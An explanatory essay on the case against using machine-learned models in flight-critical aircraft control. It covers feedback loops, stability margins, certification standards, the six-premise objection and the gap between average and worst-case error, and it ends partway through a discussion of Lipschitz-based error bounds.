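# The argument that machine learning is unsuitable for flight-critical control

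## Flight control and what certification asks of it

A flight control system uses sensors, computers and actuators to move an aircraft's control surfaces. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, software converts the pilot's stick movements into commands for those surfaces. Engineers write that software as explicit formulas whose behaviour they can analyse before flight. Machine learning instead sets the numbers in a formula by training on data or in simulation, and the result is called a learned model. Many control engineers and certification specialists think learned models should not be used in flight-critical functions, meaning those whose failure could cause the loss of the aircraft. Their objection is based on how engineers justify ordinary control software and how much evidence regulators require for it.

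### Inner loop and outer loop

Aircraft control works by feedback, which Rushby describes in its textbook form in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, a lecture from the research institute SRI International. The controller compares the desired state of the plant (the thing under control, here the aircraft) with a measurement of its actual state. It uses the difference, called the error, and the error's recent history to compute a command that should bring the error to zero. It repeats this many times a second.

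Feedback loops on an aircraft nest inside one another. Suppose an autopilot has to fly a heading of 090 degrees and the nose points at 080. An aeroplane turns by banking, so the outer loop converts the ten-degree heading error into a bank angle, say 15 degrees. The inner loop then compares those 15 degrees with the measured bank and moves the ailerons, the hinged surfaces near the wingtips, until the two agree. In a simple version the two loops are

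$$\phi_c = k_1(\psi_c - \psi), \qquad \delta = k_2(\phi_c - \phi) - k_3\,p$$

where $\psi$ is heading, $\phi$ is bank angle, $p$ is the rate of roll, $\delta$ is the aileron deflection and the subscript $c$ marks a commanded value. The constants $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ are gains, which set how strongly the controller reacts. The last term opposes any rolling motion and so damps it. Route-following has the same structure: Fly Away Simulation, a flight-simulator site, gives the example of an outer loop that turns a deviation from the route into a required bank angle, which an inner loop turns into an aileron command.

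The outer loop can take seconds to act. The inner loop usually cannot, and on some aircraft it provides stability as well as a smoother ride. *New Analysis Techniques for Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (Selier, Fielding and colleagues, 2004) points out that designers often make fighters naturally unstable to improve their performance. Such an aircraft departs from steady flight by itself unless the control system continually corrects it.

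### How engineers justify a control law

A control law is the formula together with its gains. To justify one, engineers start with a mathematical model of the aircraft, made up of equations for the forces and moments at each speed, height and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), with numbers from wind tunnels and flight tests. They use the model to check stability, which means that the aircraft settles to the controller's target state after a gust or a new command. They can prove stability by finding a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that keeps falling until the aircraft reaches that state.

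The model never matches the aircraft exactly. Rushby's list of discrepancies includes actuator performance, weight distribution, and rivets, dents, paint and dirt on the surfaces. Engineers therefore require a margin of stability, which they measure with two numbers. A feedback loop goes unstable when a correction comes back around the loop at full strength but so late that it pushes the wrong way. The gain margin, as defined in HUFOCW's course slides, is how much the loop's strength can rise before this happens. The phase margin is how much extra lag the loop can tolerate.

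Typical minimums are a gain margin of 6 decibels and a phase margin of 45 degrees, which Purdue University asked of students in a flight-test course. Six decibels is a factor of two, so the control surfaces could be twice as effective as the model predicts and the loop would still be stable. Forty-five degrees is an eighth of a cycle, so a loop whose critical frequency is one cycle per second could tolerate an eighth of a second of delay that the designers did not know about. Each margin covers one error at a time. To cover combined errors, Selier and colleagues plot gain against phase and require the loop's response to stay out of a zone around the point of instability.

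One set of gains does not work for a whole flight. The force from a given aileron deflection grows with the square of airspeed, so at twice the speed and the same height, the same deflection produces about four times the force. Gains that suit the approach would make the aircraft respond violently in cruise. Engineers therefore use gain scheduling, in which they choose gains for many combinations of speed and height, and the flight computer moves between them as conditions change. According to Rushby, there are often as many as 30 schedules, each of which the applicant has to certify, along with the blending between them.

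In standard gain scheduling, stability at every design point does not strictly prove stability as the aircraft moves between them. Weiser, Ossmann and colleagues, who designed inner-loop laws for a fly-by-wire test aircraft certified under the European rules for large aeroplanes, contrast this with their own method, which designs the controller and its schedule together and guarantees stability and robustness over the whole stated range of conditions. Engineers who use standard gain scheduling compensate for the missing guarantee with analysis at many points, simulation and flight tests.

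Selier and colleagues, who include engineers from BAE Systems, EADS and Airbus, describe five phases in developing a flight control law. Engineers first design, analyze and simulate it at the desktop. Pilots then fly it in a simulator, and after that the real hardware runs on a ground rig known as an iron bird. In the fourth phase, formal clearance, the manufacturer shows the authorities that the controller works correctly. Flight tests come last.

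To clear an aircraft, engineers find the region of speeds, heights and angles of attack in which it is safe to fly. At each point they vary the uncertain quantities within their stated ranges and look for the combination with the worst stability margin. Linear analysis is only part of this work. For one benchmark fighter, the group also simulated pull-ups with the stick fully back to check whether the aircraft would exceed 29 degrees of angle of attack or a load of 7 g. They report that in civil work such nonlinear analysis outweighs linear analysis. If a point fails, the manufacturer can restrict the flight envelope, modify the controller, or show by further investigation that the smaller margin is acceptable.

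Two features of this process matter for any comparison with machine learning. The boundary of the forbidden zone comes from practical experience, not theory, and Selier and colleagues say that small violations need not lead to restrictions. The usual industrial method also checks only a grid of points and the extremes of the uncertainty ranges. The group tried five alternatives. One, μ-analysis, can clear a whole continuous region in a single test, but it works on linear criteria and tends to be pessimistic. The industrial evaluators thought a computer search for worst cases was the most promising because it handles almost any criterion, though it cannot guarantee finding the worst case.

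### The safety scale

How much evidence a function needs depends on what happens when it fails. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the scale for transport aeroplanes in its guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The scale classifies failure conditions, which are conditions that affect the aeroplane or the people in or near it and result from one or more failures or errors. The last column below gives the design assurance level for each class.

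| Class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Upper limit per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Crew can no longer be relied on to do their tasks, or a few people suffer serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million | B |
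| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | About 1 in 1 billion | A |

"Extremely improbable" also means that nobody expects the condition to occur in the entire operating life of all aeroplanes of the type. According to the FAA, the figure of one in a billion comes from British regulators certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of one per ten million flight hours for all systems together. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so the regulators assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft and divided the limit equally among them, allowing each one per billion flight hours.

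A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would take more than three centuries to accumulate a billion hours, so nobody can demonstrate a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours simply by flying. The FAA treats this number only as a supplement to engineering judgement. With narrow exceptions, it also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, cause a catastrophe.

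Probabilities of this kind suit parts that break, but a software mistake is there from the first flight and takes effect whenever the right conditions come up. In a simple system, engineers can find such mistakes by testing everything. For a complex one, the FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing may be impossible because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical because there are too many tests. The agency instead accepts development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation.

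The design assurance level sets how rigorous that work has to be. For an individual piece of software or hardware, it is called the item development assurance level, or IDAL. The required level varies with the kind of aircraft. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for systems that could lead to loss of control.

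DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, applies all this to software. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognizes it as one acceptable means of compliance and says an applicant who uses it should meet every objective for the assigned level. Developers write requirements, refine them into a design and then into code, and record which code implements each requirement and which requirement each piece of code serves. Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, describes the testing that follows, which must show that the software meets its requirements, does nothing unintended and tolerates the specified faults. Coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. For the most critical software, the tests must produce every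 outcome of each decision and every value of each condition within it, and must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For a rule that sounds a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false and one with only the second false. A neural network fits this scheme badly because it has few such decisions and its individual numbers don't correspond to written requirements.

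### Neural networks and training

A neural network is a large formula made from many copies of a small calculation. Each node multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Engineers arrange the nodes in layers, with each layer feeding the next. A network with one hidden layer is

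$$h = \max(0,\; W_1x + b_1), \qquad y = W_2h + b_2$$

Here $x$ might hold the airspeed, bank angle and roll rate, and $y$ might be an aileron command. The tables of numbers $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the parameters, which determine the function the network computes. This example network could be tiny, but Goodloe notes that many networks have thousands of nodes in more than a hundred layers.

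Training sets the network's parameters. In supervised learning, the engineer supplies examples that pair an input with the correct output, such as pictures of runways with the runway's position marked, or flight conditions with the commands that an existing controller gave. An algorithm measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The engineer then tests the network on examples kept out of training, because the aim is to get good outputs for new inputs.

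In reinforcement learning, the network is not given the right answers. It acts, usually in a simulator, and a formula scores the results, perhaps with points for holding height and a penalty for large movements of the controls. The algorithm then changes the network's parameters to raise the total score. Developers often do all of this in simulation and stop before they install the network, although Goodloe describes reinforcement learning as happening during operation, which is also possible.

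Whether training has stopped matters a great deal for certification. A frozen model, which the FAA calls "learned AI", has parameters that no longer change once it is on the aircraft. A developer can examine it before it flies, as with any other software. The operator may record flight data for the developer to use in training a better version, but each new version has to go through safety assurance again before use.

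An adaptive controller keeps changing its parameters in flight. The FAA calls this "learning AI" and regards it as a research topic. No one can qualify each version in advance, so the assurance has to cover the learning process itself. Adaptive controllers are attractive because they might handle a damaged aircraft or an unexpected attitude, or need fewer gain schedules. They don't have to contain a neural network. Rushby sketches one design with a neural network and another that keeps re-estimating the aircraft's behaviour by recursive least squares, a form of curve fitting that updates with each new measurement.

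### Where a learned model could go

Perception is a natural first use for machine learning in aircraft. A network takes camera images and outputs the position of the runway or of another aircraft. At meetings with industry in 2023 and 2024, the FAA heard that designers wanted to begin with image processing and complex algorithms. One reason for the interest in perception, according to Goodloe, is that engineers do not know how to write a precise specification for recognising things, and learned models currently recognise them best. A learned model could also advise the pilot, for instance by proposing an airport to divert to, and let the pilot decide.

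Collision avoidance is closer to control. ACAS Xu, which Goodloe cites as a suitable use of machine learning, issues an alert when it detects a potential collision and recommends a horizontal or vertical manoeuvre. A learned model that took over guidance, the outer loop, would choose the heading, height or path. In the inner loop, it would command the control surfaces directly.

Errors of the same size can fall into different failure classes depending on where they occur. The FAA lets an applicant count on the crew to correct a failure only if the crew will recognise it and can reasonably be expected to act in time without exceptional skill. A poor choice of diversion airport usually leaves the crew minutes to correct it. A wrong elevator command may leave less than a second if the aircraft is close to the ground or is unstable without its controller. Errors in systems further from the control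 surfaces can be just as dangerous. If a camera network steers an automatic landing in fog and nothing independent checks it, an error can put the aeroplane off the runway, just as a faulty inner control loop can.

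## The objection in its strongest form

The case against learned flight control is spread over several documents. Rushby's lecture has some of it, committees of manufacturers and regulators have written more, and researchers who build neural controllers have conceded one of its most important steps. Assembled, the argument has six premises:

1. Someone must show that a flight-critical function is safe before it flies, to a standard close to certainty.
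2. A learned model's behaviour comes from fitting data, not from a specification.
3. A good fit limits the average error on a sample. It does not limit the error everywhere.
4. Testing cannot close that gap at the failure rates that regulators require.
5. The methods that give engineers confidence in other software do not transfer to learned parameters.
6. Nobody has a proof of safe closed-loop behaviour at the scale that a real aircraft needs. (Closed-loop behaviour is what the controller and the aircraft do together, when each command changes the next measurement.)

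So learned models should not hold flight-critical control.

This is an argument by elimination. Premise 1 sets the burden of proof, and the others rule out training, testing, disciplined development and mathematical proof as ways of meeting it. No premise is about how often learned controllers fail, so a successful flight demonstration does not refute the argument.

### Where the premises come from

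The fullest industry version of the objection is *AFE 87* (2020), the final report of a project at the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI) in Texas. The project's members came from Airbus, Boeing, seven other organisations that build aircraft or avionics or do aerospace research, and the FAA. The report begins with the US rule that equipment must perform its intended function "under all foreseeable operating conditions". For a learned model, those conditions may be infinite in number because they include rain, ice, failing sensors and changes of light.

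Bloomfield and Rushby write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that classical assurance requires near-complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they add that engineers need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the critical properties they require. On this view, engineers can assure traditional software because they know exactly how it works.

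The second premise is that a learned model's behaviour cannot be traced through a chain of requirements. The FAA says that a learned model breaks the chain from high-level requirements to low-level ones, because the trained algorithm itself becomes the lowest-level requirements. AVSI concludes that a training set cannot yet replace a specification, because it may be incomplete and nothing guarantees that it represents the inputs the system will receive. If the data come from a simulator, someone must also show that the simulator is accurate over the whole range of conditions.

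Requirements for flight control, unlike those for camera recognition, are easy to specify. An engineer can write that an aircraft must settle at the commanded bank angle within two seconds and never overshoot by more than three degrees. But the engineer cannot point to the weights that implement this requirement.

Premise 3 rests on the difference between two measurements. Let $f$ be the intended control function and $\hat f$ the learned model. A test on $n$ held-out examples measures the average error,

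$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat f(x_i)-f(x_i)\right|,$$

whereas safety may depend on the worst-case error over the whole set $X$ of states that the aircraft can reach,

$$\max_{x\in X}\left|\hat f(x)-f(x)\right|.$$

Suppose a network's aileron commands are within 0.1 degree of the right value except in one state in a million, where they are 25 degrees wrong. The rare errors add only 0.000025 degree to the average error, but a controller that issues 50 commands a second would make one about every five and a half hours on average. AVSI similarly worries that developers train a model on a finite set of data and expect it to behave well on new inputs, even though slight changes to an input can produce unexpected and wrong outputs.

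Even if a network's error were small everywhere, an engineer could not tell from that error how much feedback delay the network could tolerate. *On the stability analysis of optimal state feedbacks* (Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou, 2018) describes 27 networks trained at the European Space Agency to fly a simulated quadcopter in two dimensions, each on about 9.4 million examples of optimal commands. The smallest, with one layer of 50 nodes, could hover stably with a feedback delay of up to 137 milliseconds. A network with three layers of 100 nodes had less than a quarter of the smallest network's error on held-out examples, but could tolerate a delay of only 22 milliseconds. The optimal controller that both networks imitated may itself be sensitive to delay, in which case the larger network became sensitive by imitating it more accurately.

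For premise 4, AVSI relies on a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli and agrees that testing alone cannot, in practice, give the confidence that safety-critical software needs. Their argument covers life-critical software in general, including a hand-written autopilot, so premise 4 by itself gives no reason to prefer a hand-written autopilot to a deep network. Regulators accept the hand-written autopilot because of its development assurance. AVSI explains that safety assessments rely on this assurance so completely that they assign no failure probability to software.

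That makes the argument depend heavily on premise 5. In 2019, the American standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee to compare existing standards with the way developers build learned models. Both bodies published the committee's findings in 2021, SAE International as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* and EUROCAE as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns*. The aviation journalist Warwick reported in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* that the committee found existing standards inadequate for certifying safety-critical AI and concluded that the industry needs new means of compliance.

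The committee summarised its reasons in a presentation to the FAA, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Besides the broken link to requirements, it pointed out that under existing standards, people are expected to understand and audit a design, which they cannot directly do with a learned model.

According to AVSI, neither tracing nor coverage analysis can therefore show that a network does nothing unintended. The FAA regards this as the largest challenge for AI. It also doubts that engineers can carry out the usual failure analysis, which involves listing the ways each part can fail and working out the effects, because they may not be able to identify a learned model's abnormal behaviour in advance.

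Premise 6 comes partly from people who want neural controllers to succeed. Izzo and colleagues write that it is difficult to prove that such controllers are stable, or to compute how much delay and modelling error they can tolerate. Most developers give up on formal guarantees and instead run Monte Carlo experiments, which are large numbers of simulations with randomly varied conditions. Izzo and colleagues think this explains the space industry's scepticism.

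They then partly answer it. Because a network is a mathematical function, they can calculate how its outputs change with its inputs and apply standard control theory. This gives guarantees near the hover point, a limit on delay, and guarantees for starting points near a chosen trajectory. None of these covers every state the quadcopter could reach. Premise 6 is also the most vulnerable to new results, since one adequate proof for a realistic aircraft would refute it.

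### The claim that neural networks are random

Some published versions of the objection include the claim that AI is inherently non-deterministic, which defenders of the objection should drop. EUROCAE says on its AI working group's web page that AI systems, unlike other avionics software, have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". AVSI doubts that engineers can trust claims of repeatability even for a model with fixed parameters, because they may not fully understand its internal states. The FAA calls learned AI "fixed and deterministic" in one passage of its roadmap and refers to the "stochastic nature of AI" in another.

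"Fixed and deterministic" correctly describes a frozen feedforward network, which keeps no memory of earlier inputs. Its arithmetic involves no chance, so the same input on the same computer always produces the same output. A different processor may round the last digits differently, but that can happen with any program that uses decimal fractions, and engineers know how to control it.

Several features of machine learning probably encourage the mistaken belief that a trained network's behavior isn't repeatable. Training usually involves chance, because the weights start at random values and the simulator varies its starting conditions, so two training runs produce different networks. But the aircraft carries only one network, and that is the one the developer has to justify. Some models, including most chatbots, pick their outputs partly at random, but a flight controller need not. A network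 can also respond very differently to two inputs that look alike to a person. Its response is then hard to predict without running it, but still repeatable.

An adaptive controller is a harder case because its parameters can change between two identical measurements, so it may respond to them differently. Rushby was discussing these controllers, not frozen networks, when he listed as a certification difficulty that the software is no longer a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm. He thought advanced control theory might overcome two of his other difficulties, the interference between the controller and its adaptation mechanism and the lack of a fixed model against which to verify stability, but he offered no such remedy for this one. Even an adaptive controller need not involve chance. It can repeat the same commands if it starts with the same parameters and receives the same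 complete history of measurements.

Repeatability helps engineers reproduce a fault, but it does not make the controller safe. A frozen network that gives the wrong elevator command in some state will give it every time the aircraft enters that state. Running the same network on three computers does not help, because all three will produce the same wrong command. According to AVSI, running copies of any software on several computers protects against hardware failures, but this is enough only if the software itself is already trustworthy.

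The objection is also weak if it rests on the claim that a network can only repeat what was in its training data. Izzo and colleagues give a counterexample. The fastest way to bring a falling weight to a target is to push as hard as possible in one direction and then the other, so training data from such manoeuvres contain only the two extreme commands. A network trained on them can still learn that the right command at the target lies between the two, a moderate push that exactly balances gravity. The objection requires only the weaker claim that nothing in the fit guarantees a sensible answer every time.

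### The charge of "curve fitting"

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who won the Turing Award for 2011, is the best-known person to criticise machine learning as curve fitting. In a 2018 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, he said that all the impressive achievements of deep learning "amount to just curve fitting". He also said he was very impressed, because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems, so his complaint was not about inaccuracy.

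Pearl's objection was about cause and effect. A barometer falls before a storm, so anyone who has recorded both can use one to predict the other. But knowing that forcing the needle down will not bring rain requires a model of what causes what, which the records alone do not provide. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, arranges causal reasoning in a three-level hierarchy and describes seven tasks that he thought purely statistical learning could not do. He still held this view in 2023, when he discussed ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about a firing squad in an interview with Amstat News. He said that the system had no causal model, so it would need prompting from scratch for a problem about inoculations with the same structure.

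Lacking a causal model and lacking an error bound are separate defects. A fitted curve can have a proven maximum error without containing any causal information, and a causal model with the right structure can still give inaccurate numbers. Pearl's point has some force for a controller trained on recorded flights, which might learn associations that hold only while a human pilot is flying. It has less force for a controller trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, because the network's commands change what the simulated aircraft does next, and the simulator's equations already describe what causes what.

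The aviation critics describe the problem in different terms. The FAA says the implementation is learned rather than designed, and SAE International and EUROCAE speak of data-driven engineering. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) contrasts functions inferred from data with functions coded from requirements. A trade article in Military & Aerospace Electronics, *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, comes closest to what people usually mean when they dismiss a learned controller as a fitted curve. It explains that high accuracy is not enough for certification because engineers must also know how the model performs in conditions unlike its training data.

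That is premise 3, and it is a better objection than the slogan. Engineers fit curves to wind-tunnel measurements when they design ordinary control laws, so curve fitting alone cannot make machine learning unsuitable for flight-critical control.

### Three different conclusions

The claim that learned models should not hold flight-critical control can rest on the belief that such control is unsafe, that it may be safe but nobody can ever show that it is, or that nobody can show it yet. These beliefs need different premises, and people who argue about the subject often switch between them.

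The six premises do not establish that learned control is unsafe. Premise 3 allows for large errors outside the tested sample, but the argument would also have to show that such errors exist, that the aircraft will reach the states where they occur, and that they will last long enough to cause a loss. AVSI comes closest to saying this when it quotes car-safety researchers, who argue that a learned component usually has some error rate and that engineers must assume it will periodically fail. But a misread camera frame does not necessarily cause a crash. In an aircraft's inner loop, one bad command may be corrected a fiftieth of a second later, or the aircraft may already be lost by then. Engineers can determine which only by analyzing the closed loop.

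The claim that nobody can ever show learned control to be safe depends on premises 1, 4, 5 and 6, and premises 5 and 6 must hold permanently. Premises 2 and 3 explain why training does not establish that a network is safe, but they do not rule out a later proof about the finished network. The permanence of premises 5 and 6 is a strong assumption, because premise 5 describes standards that committees can rewrite and premise 6 describes the present reach of mathematics and computing. Anyone defending the claim would also have to show that different kinds of partial evidence cannot together establish safety.

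The claim that nobody can show it yet depends on the same four premises, but they only have to be true today. That makes it much easier to defend, and most of the named critics hold something like it.

| Critic | Systems discussed | Premises supported | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushby | Adaptive controllers | 5 and 6 | Attractive inside limits enforced by a certified controller |
| Izzo and colleagues | Frozen neural controllers | 6 | Proof is difficult in general, but possible near chosen states and paths |
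| AVSI | Learned models on aircraft | All six | Existing methods are insufficient; begin with frozen models and consider monitors |
| FAA | Frozen and adaptive models | 1, 2 and 5 | Not yet for critical uses; begin with less critical ones |
| SAE International and EUROCAE | Frozen models from supervised learning | 2 and 5 | New standard needed, at first only up to level C |
| Bloomfield and Rushby | AI components in general | 1, 4 and 5 | Treat the component as untrusted and check it from outside |

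Several of these positions object to a learned model only when it has final authority. Bloomfield and Rushby would let a system contain a machine-learning component that nobody understands, provided that something else guards it while it runs. Strictly, the six premises count only against a learned model whose commands reach the control surfaces unchecked. To exclude a guarded model, a critic must also argue that the guard cannot be good enough.

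"Not yet" is also incomplete without a date. In July 2024 the FAA thought that internationally agreed methods for highly critical frozen models might be possible in three to five years, between 2027 and 2029. It expected adaptive models to remain a research problem for more than three years. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish their first machine-learning standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The 2025 draft went no higher than level C, two levels below the one required for catastrophic failure conditions, and did not cover reinforcement learning, which was left to a later issue.

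Research is already aimed at more critical systems. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence, and names autonomous flight control among the promising uses. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) followed a month later and covers a learned system at the most demanding assurance level.

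## Approximation and guarantee

Premise 3 of the objection is the mathematical claim that a good fit to data limits a model's average error but not its worst-case error. This is true, but how much follows from it depends on the difference between an approximation and a guarantee.

An approximation is a function $\hat f$ used in place of an intended function $f$. A verified guarantee is a proof that some property holds for every state in a stated region $X$, under stated assumptions. The property can be a limit on the worst-case error of $\hat f$. It can also describe the closed loop without referring to $f$, for example that an aircraft starting from any state in $X$ never banks past 60 degrees.

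An approximation can have a guarantee. The sine routine in a computer's mathematics library usually evaluates a polynomial that is not equal to the sine, but its developers can prove how large the difference can get. Software can also implement a control law exactly and still give no guarantee of how the aircraft will behave, if the engineers who wrote the law used the wrong figure for the aircraft's weight.

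### The universal approximation theorem

Jorgensen, in *Neural Networks for Flight Control*, listed NASA's reasons for using neural networks in control in the mid-1990s. The first was that they can approximate arbitrary nonlinear functions. The result behind this is the universal approximation theorem, which Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved for networks with one hidden layer. Let $\sigma$ be any continuous function that approaches 0 at one end of the number line and 1 at the other. Then for any continuous function $f$ on the unit cube and any $\varepsilon>0$, there is a finite sum

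$$G(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+\theta_j)$$

with $|G(x)-f(x)|<\varepsilon$ at every point of the cube. The cube is no great restriction, because an engineer can rescale airspeed, bank angle and the other inputs to run from 0 to 1. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved a similar result for any closed and bounded region.

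The theorem applies to the worst-case error as well as the average. It therefore refutes one possible objection to learned control, that networks are too simple to represent a good control law.

The universal approximation theorem establishes that a suitable network exists, but not how to find it. Cybenko assumed that some continuous function could not be approximated by any such network and derived a contradiction, so his proof does not construct one. It also puts no limit on the number of nodes or the size of the weights, and Cybenko suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". Hornik and colleagues concluded that if a network fails in practice, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few nodes, or an output that the inputs do not fully determine. That is correct, but a certification engineer has to know whether a particular trained network has any of these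 faults, and the theorem provides no way to tell.

Training often falls short of what the theorem allows. *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation* (2020) describes experiments in which trained networks did relatively poorly on functions that, in theory, networks can approximate very well. Mathematicians have since proved that some training procedures succeed. *Learning smooth functions in high dimensions* (2024) contains one such theorem, but the procedure trains only the last layer of a network that imitates a polynomial method, and engineers seldom train controllers that way.

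The theorem also requires a continuous target, and optimal control laws often jump. In the quadcopter problem that Izzo and colleagues studied, the optimal thrust changes abruptly at the hover point. A continuous network cannot reproduce a jump, so somewhere close to it the network must be wrong by at least half the jump's height. Cybenko proved a weaker result for functions that sort inputs into classes, which also jump. A network can approximate them accurately except on a set of inputs as small as the engineer likes, but nothing guarantees where those inputs are.

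Polynomials are also universal approximators, as Weierstrass proved for functions of one variable in 1885, but this property alone does not justify trusting a polynomial to control an aircraft.

### Average error and worst-case error

A system with one variable is enough to show a tiny average error alongside complete failure. Let the state $x$ obey

$$x' = x+u,$$

where $x'$ is the rate of change of $x$ per second and $u$ is the command. Without control, $x$ grows exponentially, as a deviation does in an unstable aircraft. The ideal law $u=-2x$ turns the equation into $x'=-x$, and the state decays to zero from any starting point.

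Suppose that a learned law equals $-2x$ everywhere except between 0.4995 and 0.5005, where it is too high by 1. Between 0 and 1, the error is 1 on a thousandth of the range and 0 on the rest, so the mean error is 0.001 and the worst-case error is 1. At $x=0.5$, the correct command is $-1$, but the learned law outputs 0.

A state that starts at 0.8 falls as $0.8e^{-t}$ and reaches the upper edge of the flaw, 0.5005, after about 0.47 seconds. Inside the flaw, $x'=-x+1$, or about $+0.5$, which pushes the state back up. Just above the flaw, the state moves down again, so it sticks at 0.5005 and never returns to zero. The same happens from every starting point above the flaw, which is half the range.

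A test at random points could easily miss this. Each point misses the flaw with probability 0.999, so a thousand independent points all miss it with probability

$$0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37.$$

The measured error is then exactly zero. To cut the chance of a miss to 1 per cent, the tester needs about 4,600 points.

Even the true average is misleading here, because it treats every state between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Holding the state at 0.5005 requires the learned law's command to average about $-0.5$, whereas the ideal command is $-1$. The average error in operation is therefore about 0.5, or 500 times the test figure. A controller influences which states occur, so an average over test points need not resemble the average in flight. Statistical generalisation bounds can extend an average from the sample to all inputs drawn in the same way, but they still describe only an average.

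One closed-loop simulation run from 0.8 is enough to find the flaw, since every path from above has to cross 0.5. The simulator's time steps have to be shorter than about two milliseconds, because with longer steps the simulated state can jump over the flaw. With a real controller that updated its command only 50 times a second, the state would usually jump over it too and reach zero. The harm an error does depends on the control loop as well as on the size of the error.

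With many state variables, simulated paths can go around a flaw. Suppose that nine variables each run from 0 to 1 and the flaw is a box covering a tenth of each range. If the paths cover the space evenly, the chance that a given path passes through the box is roughly the box's cross-section, $0.1^8$, or one in a hundred million. Ten thousand simulations would almost certainly miss it.

Training produces errors of this kind in practice. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 samples of the function $\log(\sin 50x+2)+\sin 5x$. Its mean error was 0.0028 and its worst error was 0.19, nearly 70 times the mean. They also ran 8,640 experiments in which one network was trained to copy another from samples. In the case they plot, the worst error was about eleven times the mean, because the network being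 copied had narrow spikes that fell between the samples.

They then proved that sampling alone cannot rule out such errors with a practical number of samples. The proof uses a bump that is zero at every sample point. A fairly small network can compute the bump, but no training algorithm can distinguish it from a function that is zero everywhere, because the samples are identical. The theorem covers ReLU networks, whose nodes replace negative values with zero. The number of samples needed to guarantee a given worst-case error grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 15 inputs, seven layers, moderate limits on the weights and a tolerance of 1/1024, the number exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. The limit still applies if each sample is chosen based on the earlier ones.

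*Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) considers functions that networks can approximate with an error that falls very quickly as the networks grow. Even for these functions, the worst-case error that any method can guarantee from $N$ samples of a function with $d$ inputs falls no faster than about $N^{-1/d}$. At that rate, halving the error for a function with five inputs takes about 32 times as many samples.

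These results support premise 3, but they apply to a learner who knows only the samples and the general type of function. Berner and colleagues point out that further knowledge of the target can remove the barrier. A certification engineer also has an advantage over the learner, because the engineer can read every weight in the finished network.

### From a grid of checks to a guarantee

The engineer can use the weights to bound how fast the network's output changes. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving the input by a distance $r$ never changes the output by more than $Lr$. Let $L_f$ be the constant of the intended law and $L_n$ that of the network. The error between them has Lipschitz constant at most $L_f+L_n$, since at worst one function rises while the other falls. *Function Approximation with Randomly Initialized Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same step to analyze an adaptive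 controller.

Now compare the network with the intended law at points spaced $h$ apart, and let $e$ be the largest error at any of them. Every other point in the range lies within $h/2$ of a checked point, so the error anywhere is at most

$$e+(L_f+L_n)\,\frac{h}{2}.$$

For the law $u=-2x$, $L_f$ is 2. An engineer checks the network at 101 points from 0 to 1, spaced 0.01 apart. If the network's constant is 6 and the largest error found is 0.01, then the error anywhere between 0 and 1, including at untested points, is at most $0.01+8\times0.005=0.05$.

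The engineer would catch the flaw at 0.5. A network's output cannot jump, so suppose it climbs to the extra 1 over a distance of 0.0001. The network's Lipschitz constant is then about 10,000, and the same grid gives a bound of about 50 for commands that should never exceed 2 in size. That bound is useless, but the engineer can see that and use a finer grid.

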